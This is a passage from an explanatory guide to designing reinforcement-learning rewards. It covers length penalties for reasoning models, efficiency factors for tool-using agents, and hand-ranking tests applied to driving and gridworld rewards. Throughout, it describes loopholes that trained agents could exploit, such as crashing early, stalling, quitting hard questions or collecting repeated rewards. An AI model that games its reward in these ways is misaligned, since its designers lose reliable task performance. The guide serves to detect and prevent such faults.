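Correcting the formula removes a pull towards long wrong answers, but it leaves a reward that puts no price on length. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, adds a price near the maximum. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1. The length penalty is zero up to 16,384 tokens and then grows evenly to 1 at 20,480, where the system cuts the answer off:

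| Length in tokens | Right answer | Wrong or unfinished answer |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 16,384 | 1 | −1 |
| 18,432 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 20,480 | 0 | −2 |

A right answer of any length scores more than a wrong one. Stopping at 16,384 tokens with a wrong answer scores −1, and running out of tokens scores −2, so a model that is still undecided at 16,384 tokens scores higher by guessing. Below that length, the penalty gives the model no reason to be brief.

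The developers first tried leaving cut-off answers out of training, because penalising them can punish sound reasoning that merely ran long. This raised the score on AIME 2024, a set of hard competition problems, from 30 to 36 per cent. However, training then discourages wrong answers that finish but not those that are cut off, so a model that usually fails might learn not to finish. The graduated penalty came later and raised the score from 38 to 41 per cent, equivalent to about one of the test's 30 problems. The developers added their techniques one at a time, and the gain might have been different in another order.

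They also switched to averaging over all tokens because they noticed that very long answers often contained gibberish and repeated words, which the original formula penalised too weakly. This raised the score by only 1 point, but they report steadier training and healthier growth in length.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *LEASH*, adjust the penalty during training instead of fixing it in advance. For an answer of L tokens and a target of L*, the reward is

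±1 − λ × max(0, L/L* − 1)

The weight λ rises when the average answer is longer than the target and falls when it is shorter. With λ = 0.1 and a target of 4,000 tokens, a correct answer of 8,000 tokens scores 0.9. The penalty applies only to answers longer than the target, because otherwise an answer far below it would earn a bonus even if it was wrong.

The researchers also clip the reward so that it never falls below −1. A wrong answer already scores −1, so its length doesn't affect the reward. Clipping avoids early-termination bias, but it also gives the model no reason to cut short a hopeless attempt.

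They tested a fixed and an adaptive λ on four sets of competition problems:

| Model | Target | λ | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | None (original model) | – | 33.1% | 15,727 |
| | 4,000 | Fixed | 31.5% | 6,635 |
| | 4,000 | Adaptive | 33.9% | 5,873 |
| 4 billion parameters | None (original model) | – | 75.5% | 19,553 |
| | 12,000 | Fixed | 73.5% | 15,953 |
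| | 12,000 | Adaptive | 74.6% | 14,428 |
| | 8,000 | Fixed | 69.9% | 12,072 |
| | 8,000 | Adaptive | 70.1% | 12,042 |

The abstract's claim of a 60 per cent reduction in length fits only the smaller model, whose answers became 63 per cent shorter with slightly higher accuracy. The larger model lost 5.5 points of accuracy while its answers became 38 per cent shorter, and adapting λ hardly helped at that target. The table compares each trained model with the original, but not with a model given the same extra training without the penalty. Extra training alone might have raised accuracy, so the penalty may have reduced it by more than these figures suggest.

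### Putting a price on an agent's actions

An agent that uses tools can waste actions as well as text. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BENCH2ROBUST*, trained customer-service agents to cope with failing tools and multiplied the reward for a completed task by an efficiency factor. If n is the length of the episode, presumably counted in actions, the factor is

max(0.3, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − 12))

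| Actions | Efficiency factor |
|---|---|
| 12 or fewer | 1.00 |
| 13 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.84 |
| 30 | 0.64 |
| 40 | 0.44 |
| 47 or more | 0.30 |

Each action from the 13th to the 47th therefore lowers the reward for success by 0.02, so an agent that checks a finished booking five more times, from action 15 to action 20, loses 0.10. Actions after the 47th, including such checks, don't lower the reward any further.

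An unfinished task earns 0.3 times the share of required actions that the agent took, with no reduction for length. Finishing late can therefore never score less than stopping short, but it may score only slightly more. After 47 actions, an agent that has taken five of six required actions gets 0.25 for stopping and 0.30 for finishing, so it has little reason to take the last one. After 20 actions, it would get 0.25 for stopping and 0.84 for finishing.

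Failure receives the same reward after 50 actions as after five, so an agent that is about to give up loses nothing by trying again, unless it repeats itself. A separate factor reduces the whole reward to zero after four or more identical calls, even if the agent completes the task.

The researchers also built tasks that the agent can't complete because every route is blocked. The right response is to stop and hand the problem to a person. They didn't reward this response, because doing so could encourage agents to give up on tasks they could complete. The reward therefore doesn't cover when to stop on an impossible task, and the instruction to stop comes from the prompt.

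The main experiments don't test the efficiency factor separately. When alternative tools were available, and both trained and untrained agents had the same kind of written notes on recovering from failures, the trained agents used fewer tokens and steps and completed slightly more tasks (45.5 per cent against 43.6). A penalty on actions could explain this, but the trained agents may also have learned better ways to recover. Each trained model comes from a single training run.

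### Answers that stop too early

A penalty on length can make an answer worse by cutting off reasoning the model needed. The comparison in *LEASH* includes L1-Max, which other researchers had trained under length control and whose answers were 82 per cent shorter than the original model's. Its accuracy rose from 63.3 to 68.2 per cent on AMC, the easiest of the four sets, but fell by about 3 points on the other three. The 4-billion-parameter model with a target of 8,000 tokens lost 2.7 points on AMC and 8.1 on AIME 2025. The losses are largest on problems that probably need the most working, as we would expect if the models stopped too early.

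In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) looked for the length at which accuracy is highest. They trained three models with several kinds of length control at different strengths. In many cases accuracy rose with average length, reached a peak and then flattened or fell. One model with 4 billion parameters scored 24.7 per cent on AIME 2024 when its answers averaged about 6,600 tokens, but 19.5 per cent when it had no length penalty and its answers averaged over 12,000. Another model did at least as well without a penalty as with one on most of the maths tests, so moderate shortening doesn't always help.

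They also sampled many answers to each question and checked whether the most common one was right. In two of the models, the versions that wrote the least gave scattered answers, and their most common answer was wrong more often. Training had pushed these versions to answer before their reasoning settled on a result. At the longest lengths, the most common answer was right more often, but individual answers differed from it more. Someone who samples many answers and takes a vote may therefore want longer answers than someone who samples one.

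The size of the length penalty on difficult questions affects how soon the model gives up on them. Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1, each token incurs a penalty of 0.0001, and the model solves a certain question half the time if it writes 8,000 tokens. Trying returns 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3 on average, and giving up at once returns about zero. ALP, one method that Nohara and colleagues tested, multiplies the penalty by the model's success rate on the question. This lowers the total penalty to 0.4, so trying returns 0.1 on average. On a question the model never solves, ALP still applies a small minimum penalty, so giving up remains the better choice.

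LASER-DE, one of the methods in *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025), goes further and gives wrong answers that exceed the target length the same bonus that right answers get for staying within it. This keeps a model from stopping too soon on difficult questions, but when a model is likely to be wrong, it can earn the bonus by writing more. In Li and colleagues' comparison, LASER-DE made the 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers 53 per cent shorter and raised accuracy by 1.5 points, so the bonus did no obvious harm there.

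### Long runs that the reward does not explain

A model may also keep writing or repeating itself for reasons unrelated to the reward. Liu and colleagues gave 500 maths questions to several base models, which had learned only to continue text. Without a suitable prompt format, some often continued the text instead of answering. One of them, DeepSeek-V3-Base, also produced phrases such as "Wait, I'm overthinking" before any reinforcement learning. A designer who finds this behaviour in a trained model should check whether the base model already had it.

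Repetition can also become common when the reward discourages it. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues needed a constraint that kept the trained model close to the original. Without it, training collapsed within 25 to 30 rounds and the repetition rate passed 80 per cent. Their reward gives zero to an agent that repeats a call four times and at least 0.3 to one that finishes without repeating itself. But this may not correct the repetition once it is established, because if every attempt in a group scores zero, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

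Other agents fail because they lack information. In the same study, an untrained agent completed 20.1 per cent of tasks when tools failed. Giving it notes on which errors tend to clear up and which tools can replace others raised this to 36.9 per cent without any training. Training on the reward raised it to 26.4 per cent when the agent was tested without notes. An agent that keeps calling a blocked tool may therefore benefit more from knowing about an alternative than from a larger penalty for each call.

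Nohara and colleagues' results suggest that long answers, too, may result from a fault in training rather than in the reward. Without a length penalty, the reward counts only correctness, so the model that scored 24.7 per cent with shorter answers would earn the higher return if it was also more accurate on the training questions. Training without the penalty would then have failed to find a policy that the reward already favoured. A length penalty can still help in that case by steering training towards that policy.

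## Testing a reward before and after training

Comparing the returns of good and bad behaviour takes the least effort before training, when the designer needs only a few imagined runs and some arithmetic. After training, the designer can repeat the comparison with runs the agent produced.

### Ranking a few runs by hand

1. Write down at least four runs that end differently: finishing fast, finishing slowly, never finishing and crashing early.
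2. Before calculating anything, ask the people the agent will affect to rank the runs from best to worst.
3. Compute the return of each run, using the discount factor and time limit planned for training.
4. Compare the two orders. A pair in the wrong order is a fault in the reward, and so is a tie where people have a clear preference.
5. After any change to the reward, recompute every run, because correcting one pair can reverse another.

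One of the rewards that Cui and colleagues used on their highway makes a good example. At each step, a car loses 0.9 and gains 0.1 times the average speed as a share of the maximum, and it receives 20 when it leaves. The figures below are a calculation from that formula, not a finding of their study. If traffic moves at half the maximum speed, each step gives −0.9 + 0.05 = −0.85. Without discounting, the four runs compare as follows:

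| Run | Calculation | Return | Rank by return | Rank people would probably give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave after 100 steps | 100 × −0.85 + 20 | −65 | 2 | 1 |
| Leave after 400 steps | 400 × −0.85 + 20 | −320 | 3 | 2 |
| Never leave (2,000 steps) | 2,000 × −0.85 | −1,700 | 4 | 3 |
| Crash at step 20, with no crash penalty | 20 × −0.85 | −17 | 1 | 4 |

The reward ranks the three runs without a crash correctly, so it gives a car no reason to park. However, the run with the crash has the highest return of the four. Discounting at 0.998, as in the experiment, changes the returns to about −61, −225, −417 and −17 but does not change their order.

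By the crash condition for step penalties, the crash would rank below the fast exit with a crash penalty above 48, below the slow exit with one above 303, and last with one above 1,683. A penalty of 1,700 would rank even a crash on the first step last.

Cui and colleagues' simulator prevents crashes, so the fast exit is the best possible run in it, and training there would not reveal the problem. The problem could appear if someone reused the reward in a simulator that allows collisions. The designer should therefore also test the reward on runs that the simulator rules out, or at least record that the reward depends on the simulator's safety limits.

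### Scoring the agreement

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a single number for how well the two orders agree, the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*. A person ranks some or all of the runs, and the coefficient compares each ranked pair with the order of the returns. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) gives the formula as

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

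P is the number of pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only by return, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. A score of 1 means full agreement and −1 means complete disagreement.

The four highway runs make six pairs. The reward ranks the three pairs without the crash correctly and the three with it wrongly, so it scores 0. A crash penalty of 1,700 raises the score to 1. A reward for average speed alone also scores 0. At 0.5 per step, it gives the same runs returns of 50, 200, 1,000 and 10, which correctly puts the crash last but reverses the order of the other three. Since opposite faults can have the same score, the designer still has to check which pairs the reward ranks wrongly.

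The coefficient scores the reward and the discount factor together. Suppose the maze robot receives 1 for escaping, and people prefer escaping after 10 steps to escaping after 100, and either to never escaping. Without discounting, the two escapes tie and the score is 2/√6, or about 0.82. With a discount factor of 0.99, the score is 1.

Any such score covers only the runs that someone thought to include, and the designer may also be wrong about how the environment works. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) describes a supervisor who wants an agent to reach a safe end state by pressing one of two switches, but confuses the switches. Any reward that looks right to the supervisor leads the agent to the unsafe state. The paper also proves that in some cases no single reward can work both in the environment as the person imagines it and in the real one. A designer can catch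 some of these mistakes by scripting the runs in the simulator and checking the returns there, instead of only calculating them.

Mechergui and Sreedharan call a reward misspecified if any policy best under it breaks one of the user's expectations. They express these expectations as limits on how often the agent visits certain states, such as never entering a crash state. This test is stricter than ranking a few runs because it covers every best policy, including those the designer did not imagine.

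### What Knox and colleagues found in published rewards

Knox and colleagues compared runs in this way as part of a review of 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving. They included all 13 papers they had found on the subject in leading robotics and machine-learning venues when the survey began, and six from respected venues that focus on autonomous driving. They arbitrarily picked ten of the 19 for closer study and wrote to the researchers for missing details.

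They applied eight checks. Failing any of the first four indicates a fault in the reward, and failing any of the last four is a warning.

| Check | What counts as failing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward contains hints about how to drive, without a good argument that they are safe | 13 of 19 papers contained hints; none of the 8 studied closely discussed a safety guarantee |
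| Preference order | The returns rank two runs differently from people | 7 of 9 rewards failed |
| Risk tolerance | The reward favours driving at a crash rate people would reject | All 9 failed |
| Learnable loopholes | A trained agent shows bad behaviour that the reward encourages | No catastrophic cases; one racing car kept to the centre of the track when it should not have |
| Missing outcomes | The reward leaves out something people care about | No count given |
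| Redundant outcomes | The reward counts the same outcome more than once | No count given |
| Trial-and-error design | The designer adjusted the reward until the agent did well | All 8 whose designers described their process |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits the full reward, discount factor, ending conditions or step length | 9 of 10 papers |

For the preference check, they compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays safely parked. They could make this comparison for nine of the ten rewards. They ignored discounting, assumed good driving before the crash, and usually assumed a 1-kilometre route when a paper gave no route length.

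| Driving task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded streets | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |
| Junctions with blocked views | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Town driving, reward per metre | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Town driving, reward for speed | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Town driving, target speed | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Town driving, planned manoeuvres | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| Roundabout | 602 | −50 | 1,225 |
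| Highway overtaking | 674 | 0 | 1,358 |
| Racing game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |

(For crowded streets, the paper's appendix prints −516 for the crash. The reward formula gives −2,342, which is also the only value that fits the paper's next calculation.)

Only the rewards for crowded streets and blocked views rank the parked car above the crash. The per-metre town reward shows why others fail. Driving half the route earns 500, while total damage to the car subtracts 0.00002 and swerving fully into the wrong lane subtracts 2. Knox and colleagues say that real-world safety standards should not apply to the racing game.

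Arriving has the highest return in every row, so a perfect driver would gain nothing by crashing. The fault matters for drivers that sometimes crash, because the reward still favours sending them out. The highway reward in the worked example is worse, because an unpenalised crash there has a higher return than even a fast arrival.

Adding a slow arrival to the comparison shows another fault, which is that a car can get a higher return by driving below the target speed. The target-speed reward gives up to 1 per step, minus 1/40 for each kilometre per hour above or below the target. At the target of 30 kilometres an hour, a 1-kilometre trip takes 1,200 steps and returns 1,200. At 20 kilometres an hour, each step gives only 0.75, but the trip takes 1,800 steps and returns 1,350. The cars could not benefit from this in training because they kept driving past any destination until they made a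 mistake. The fault would matter only if someone reused the reward in a task that ends on arrival.

### How many crashes a reward accepts

A reward can rank every run correctly and still favour far too much risk. Knox and colleagues test this by comparing a safe run with a gamble that ends in either success or a crash. If success has probability p, the two options are equally good when

p = (return of safe run − return of crash) / (return of success − return of crash)

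For the junctions with blocked views, p is (−1 + 10.1)/(0.8 + 10.1), or about 0.83. Driving therefore has a higher expected return than staying parked if the car completes more than about five trips per crash. Each trip is only about 20 metres, so the break-even rate is roughly one crash every 110 metres. For the strictest of the nine rewards, the one for crowded streets, the break-even rate is about one crash per kilometre, which Knox and colleagues estimate is 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States.

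The same test is useful for the highway reward after adding the crash penalty of 1,700. Let the safe run be leaving after 400 steps, and let the gamble end in either leaving after 100 steps or crashing at step 20. The crash now returns −1,717, so

p = (−320 + 1,717)/(−65 + 1,717) ≈ 0.85

This reward has an alignment score of 1, yet it favours the faster drive even if that drive crashes in one trip out of seven. For it to favour the faster drive only when crashes occur in at most one trip in 10,000, the crash penalty would have to be about 2.55 million. The faster drive saves 300 steps, or 150 seconds, so this penalty makes one crash equivalent to about 417 hours of delay. A penalty this large would probably have to be phased in during training.

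### Designing by trial and error

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 experienced practitioners, and 92 per cent said they had designed their latest reward by trial and error. The researchers then watched 30 people design rewards this way. The participants came from four US research universities and had all studied or used reinforcement learning, and 17 were doctoral students.

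Each participant had an hour to train an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. They chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty. The aim is for the agent to spend as many of the 200 steps as possible without hunger.

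With food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 final rewards led to the intended behaviour under an ideal learner. With food and water in opposite corners, only 14 did, so 53 per cent of the participants had designed a reward that failed in at least some layouts. The longer walk made staying by the water more attractive.

One participant gave a reward of −1 for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and never eat, because the agent can collect 0.3 repeatedly by drinking. The values look reasonable as judgements of how good each state is, but comparing the return from 200 steps at the water with the return from a run that alternates between food and water would have exposed the fault.

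Most participants (83 per cent) chose values by judging how good each state was, and only 30 per cent mentioned that rewards add up over time. Booth and colleagues consider this the main cause of the faulty rewards. Nearly all participants also added rewards for things other than eating, although every available algorithm could learn from a reward for eating alone.

The study also reports that 15 of 22 participants (68 per cent) *overfitted* their reward, meaning that they had tuned it to one algorithm or group of settings. The researchers tested every reward each participant had tried, using three standard algorithms. They counted a final choice as overfitted if, with any of the three algorithms, an earlier one beat it by at least 20,000 hunger-free steps over 5,000 episodes. This is only 4 steps per 200-step episode, and some differences of that size could be due to chance because the test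 compared several rewards under three algorithms. The problem was probably serious for fewer than 68 per cent of participants, but some cases were extreme. With one algorithm, a participant's earlier reward gave about 28 hunger-free steps per episode and the final one about 0.2.

Booth and colleagues also compared 5,196 rewards under different settings of Q-learning. The rankings of the rewards at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 were almost uncorrelated (0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1). An agent trained with one reward had about 6 hunger-free steps per episode at 0.99 and 47 at 0.8. These figures cover all of training, so they reflect how fast the agent learned as well as how well it behaved in the end. A designer still has good reason to test a reward again after changing the discount factor, though all of the results come from one small task with a known measure of success.

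The researchers recommend defining one reward to state the task and another to help the agent learn, so that the designer can tune the second without changing what counts as success. Knox and colleagues similarly accept changing the true reward after watching an agent only if its behaviour has changed the designer's understanding of what the task requires. The designer should therefore keep the ranking of runs fixed during tuning and require each new version of the reward to match it.

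### What to watch after training

Plotting each run's return against its length shows whether longer runs have higher returns. Under the highway formula, with traffic at half the maximum speed, the return of runs that reach the exit should fall by 0.85 for each extra step. If return rises with length, the agent probably gains by staying, and if it is flat, the reward may not depend on time. It also helps to recompute a few returns by hand, because a mismatch, like the one in Cui and colleagues' reported returns, suggests that the code and the written reward differ.

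Counting exits, crashes and time-limit endings separately shows whether some cars stay until the time limit, which an average run length can hide. If 84 per cent of cars leave after 100 steps and 16 per cent stay for all 2,000, the average is about 400 steps, the same as if every car left after about 400.

The designer can test the agent with a measure outside the reward, such as outflow for the highway. Zhang and colleagues report average speed as well, because congested and uncongested traffic can have the same outflow. If the designer keeps adjusting the reward to improve one measure, that measure is no longer an independent check, so it helps to save another for the final test.

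The most useful recordings to watch are those of the runs with the highest returns, the longest runs and a few chosen at random. When a recording shows bad behaviour, Knox and colleagues suggest changing the run just enough to remove that behaviour, then comparing the returns of the two versions. If the original has the higher return, the reward probably has a loophole.

Suppose a car stops for 100 steps while traffic averages 13 metres per second and the maximum is 30. Under a reward for average speed alone, the stop adds about 43 to the car's return, so the reward is at fault. Under the combined reward, the stop subtracts about 86, which suggests a problem with the training. The designer should rerun the simulation without the stop, since removing it also changes how other cars drive.

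The table lists common symptoms, with the likeliest cause and the first thing to try.

| Symptom | Likely cause | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Return rises as episodes lengthen, and most runs reach the time limit | The agent earns more by staying | Add a step penalty larger than the most it can earn per step |
| Most runs reach the time limit, although finishing has the higher return | Training has settled on a poor policy | Keep the reward, and start from a better policy or nearer the exit |
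| Many runs reach the time limit just short of the goal | The limit is too short | Raise the limit |
| Runs finish, but slowly, and length hardly affects return | The reward does not depend on time | Add a small step penalty or use a discount factor below 1 |
| Return rises as episodes shorten, but successes do not | The agent ends episodes early to avoid penalties | Raise the crash penalty, or let the episode continue after a crash |
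| The agent circles or returns to the same milestone | It can collect a progress reward repeatedly | Subtract as much for losing progress, using potential-based shaping |
| Return rises while the outside measure falls | The reward measures the wrong quantity or leaves people out | Reward the outside measure, or count those left out |
| Returns in the training log differ from those computed by hand | The code and the written reward differ | Correct the code before changing the reward |
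| Results are good only in the training conditions | The training conditions were too narrow | Train and test in more varied conditions |

A symptom can have more than one cause, so the designer should compute the relevant returns before applying a remedy. Repeating the tests with the largest planned network is also worthwhile, because some faults in Pan and colleagues' traffic tasks appeared only as networks grew.

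### Testing in more than one setting

Good results in one kind of traffic may not carry over to another. Zhang and colleagues trained 30 policies, one for each combination of three highway inflows (1,650, 1,850 and 2,000 vehicles an hour), five shares of AVs (from 10 to 100 per cent) and two ways of placing the AVs in traffic (evenly or at random). They tested each policy 100 times, with the same random seeds they used for all-human traffic.

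One policy, trained at an inflow of 1,650, produced lower outflow and lower speeds as inflow rose towards 2,000. A designer who tested it only at 1,650 would not have seen this. Policies trained with randomly placed AVs did better than those trained with evenly spaced AVs, even when the AVs in the test were evenly spaced. Zhang and colleagues suggest that random placement gave the cars more varied experience. The most robust policy came from training with random placement, the highest inflow and 30 per cent AVs.

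They chose this policy by its results on the single-lane road, so those results probably overstate its performance slightly. Roads with a second ramp or lane are a fairer test because they weren't used to choose the policy. When the second ramp was 200 to 800 metres after the first, the gain over human drivers was smallest at 200 metres, where congestion at the second ramp affected traffic at the first and approaching AVs could not observe that congestion.

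Zhang and colleagues write in one version of the paper that the policy "slightly reduces" congestion on this road, and in the workshop version that it "effectively reduces" congestion. The outflows plotted for this road, including those for human drivers, differ by at most about 50 vehicles an hour, or 3 per cent, so "slightly" seems more accurate. On the two-lane road, AVs drove only in the right lane, and outflow was significantly higher than with human drivers at every inflow tested. All the simulated human drivers were equally aggressive, so the tests don't show how well the policy would work with a mixture of cautious and aggressive drivers.

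These tests varied the traffic but not the reward. A designer can check a reward across conditions by repeating the hand calculation at several traffic speeds. For example, the exit bonus of 20 with no step penalty is large enough in near-standstill traffic but far too small in flowing traffic.
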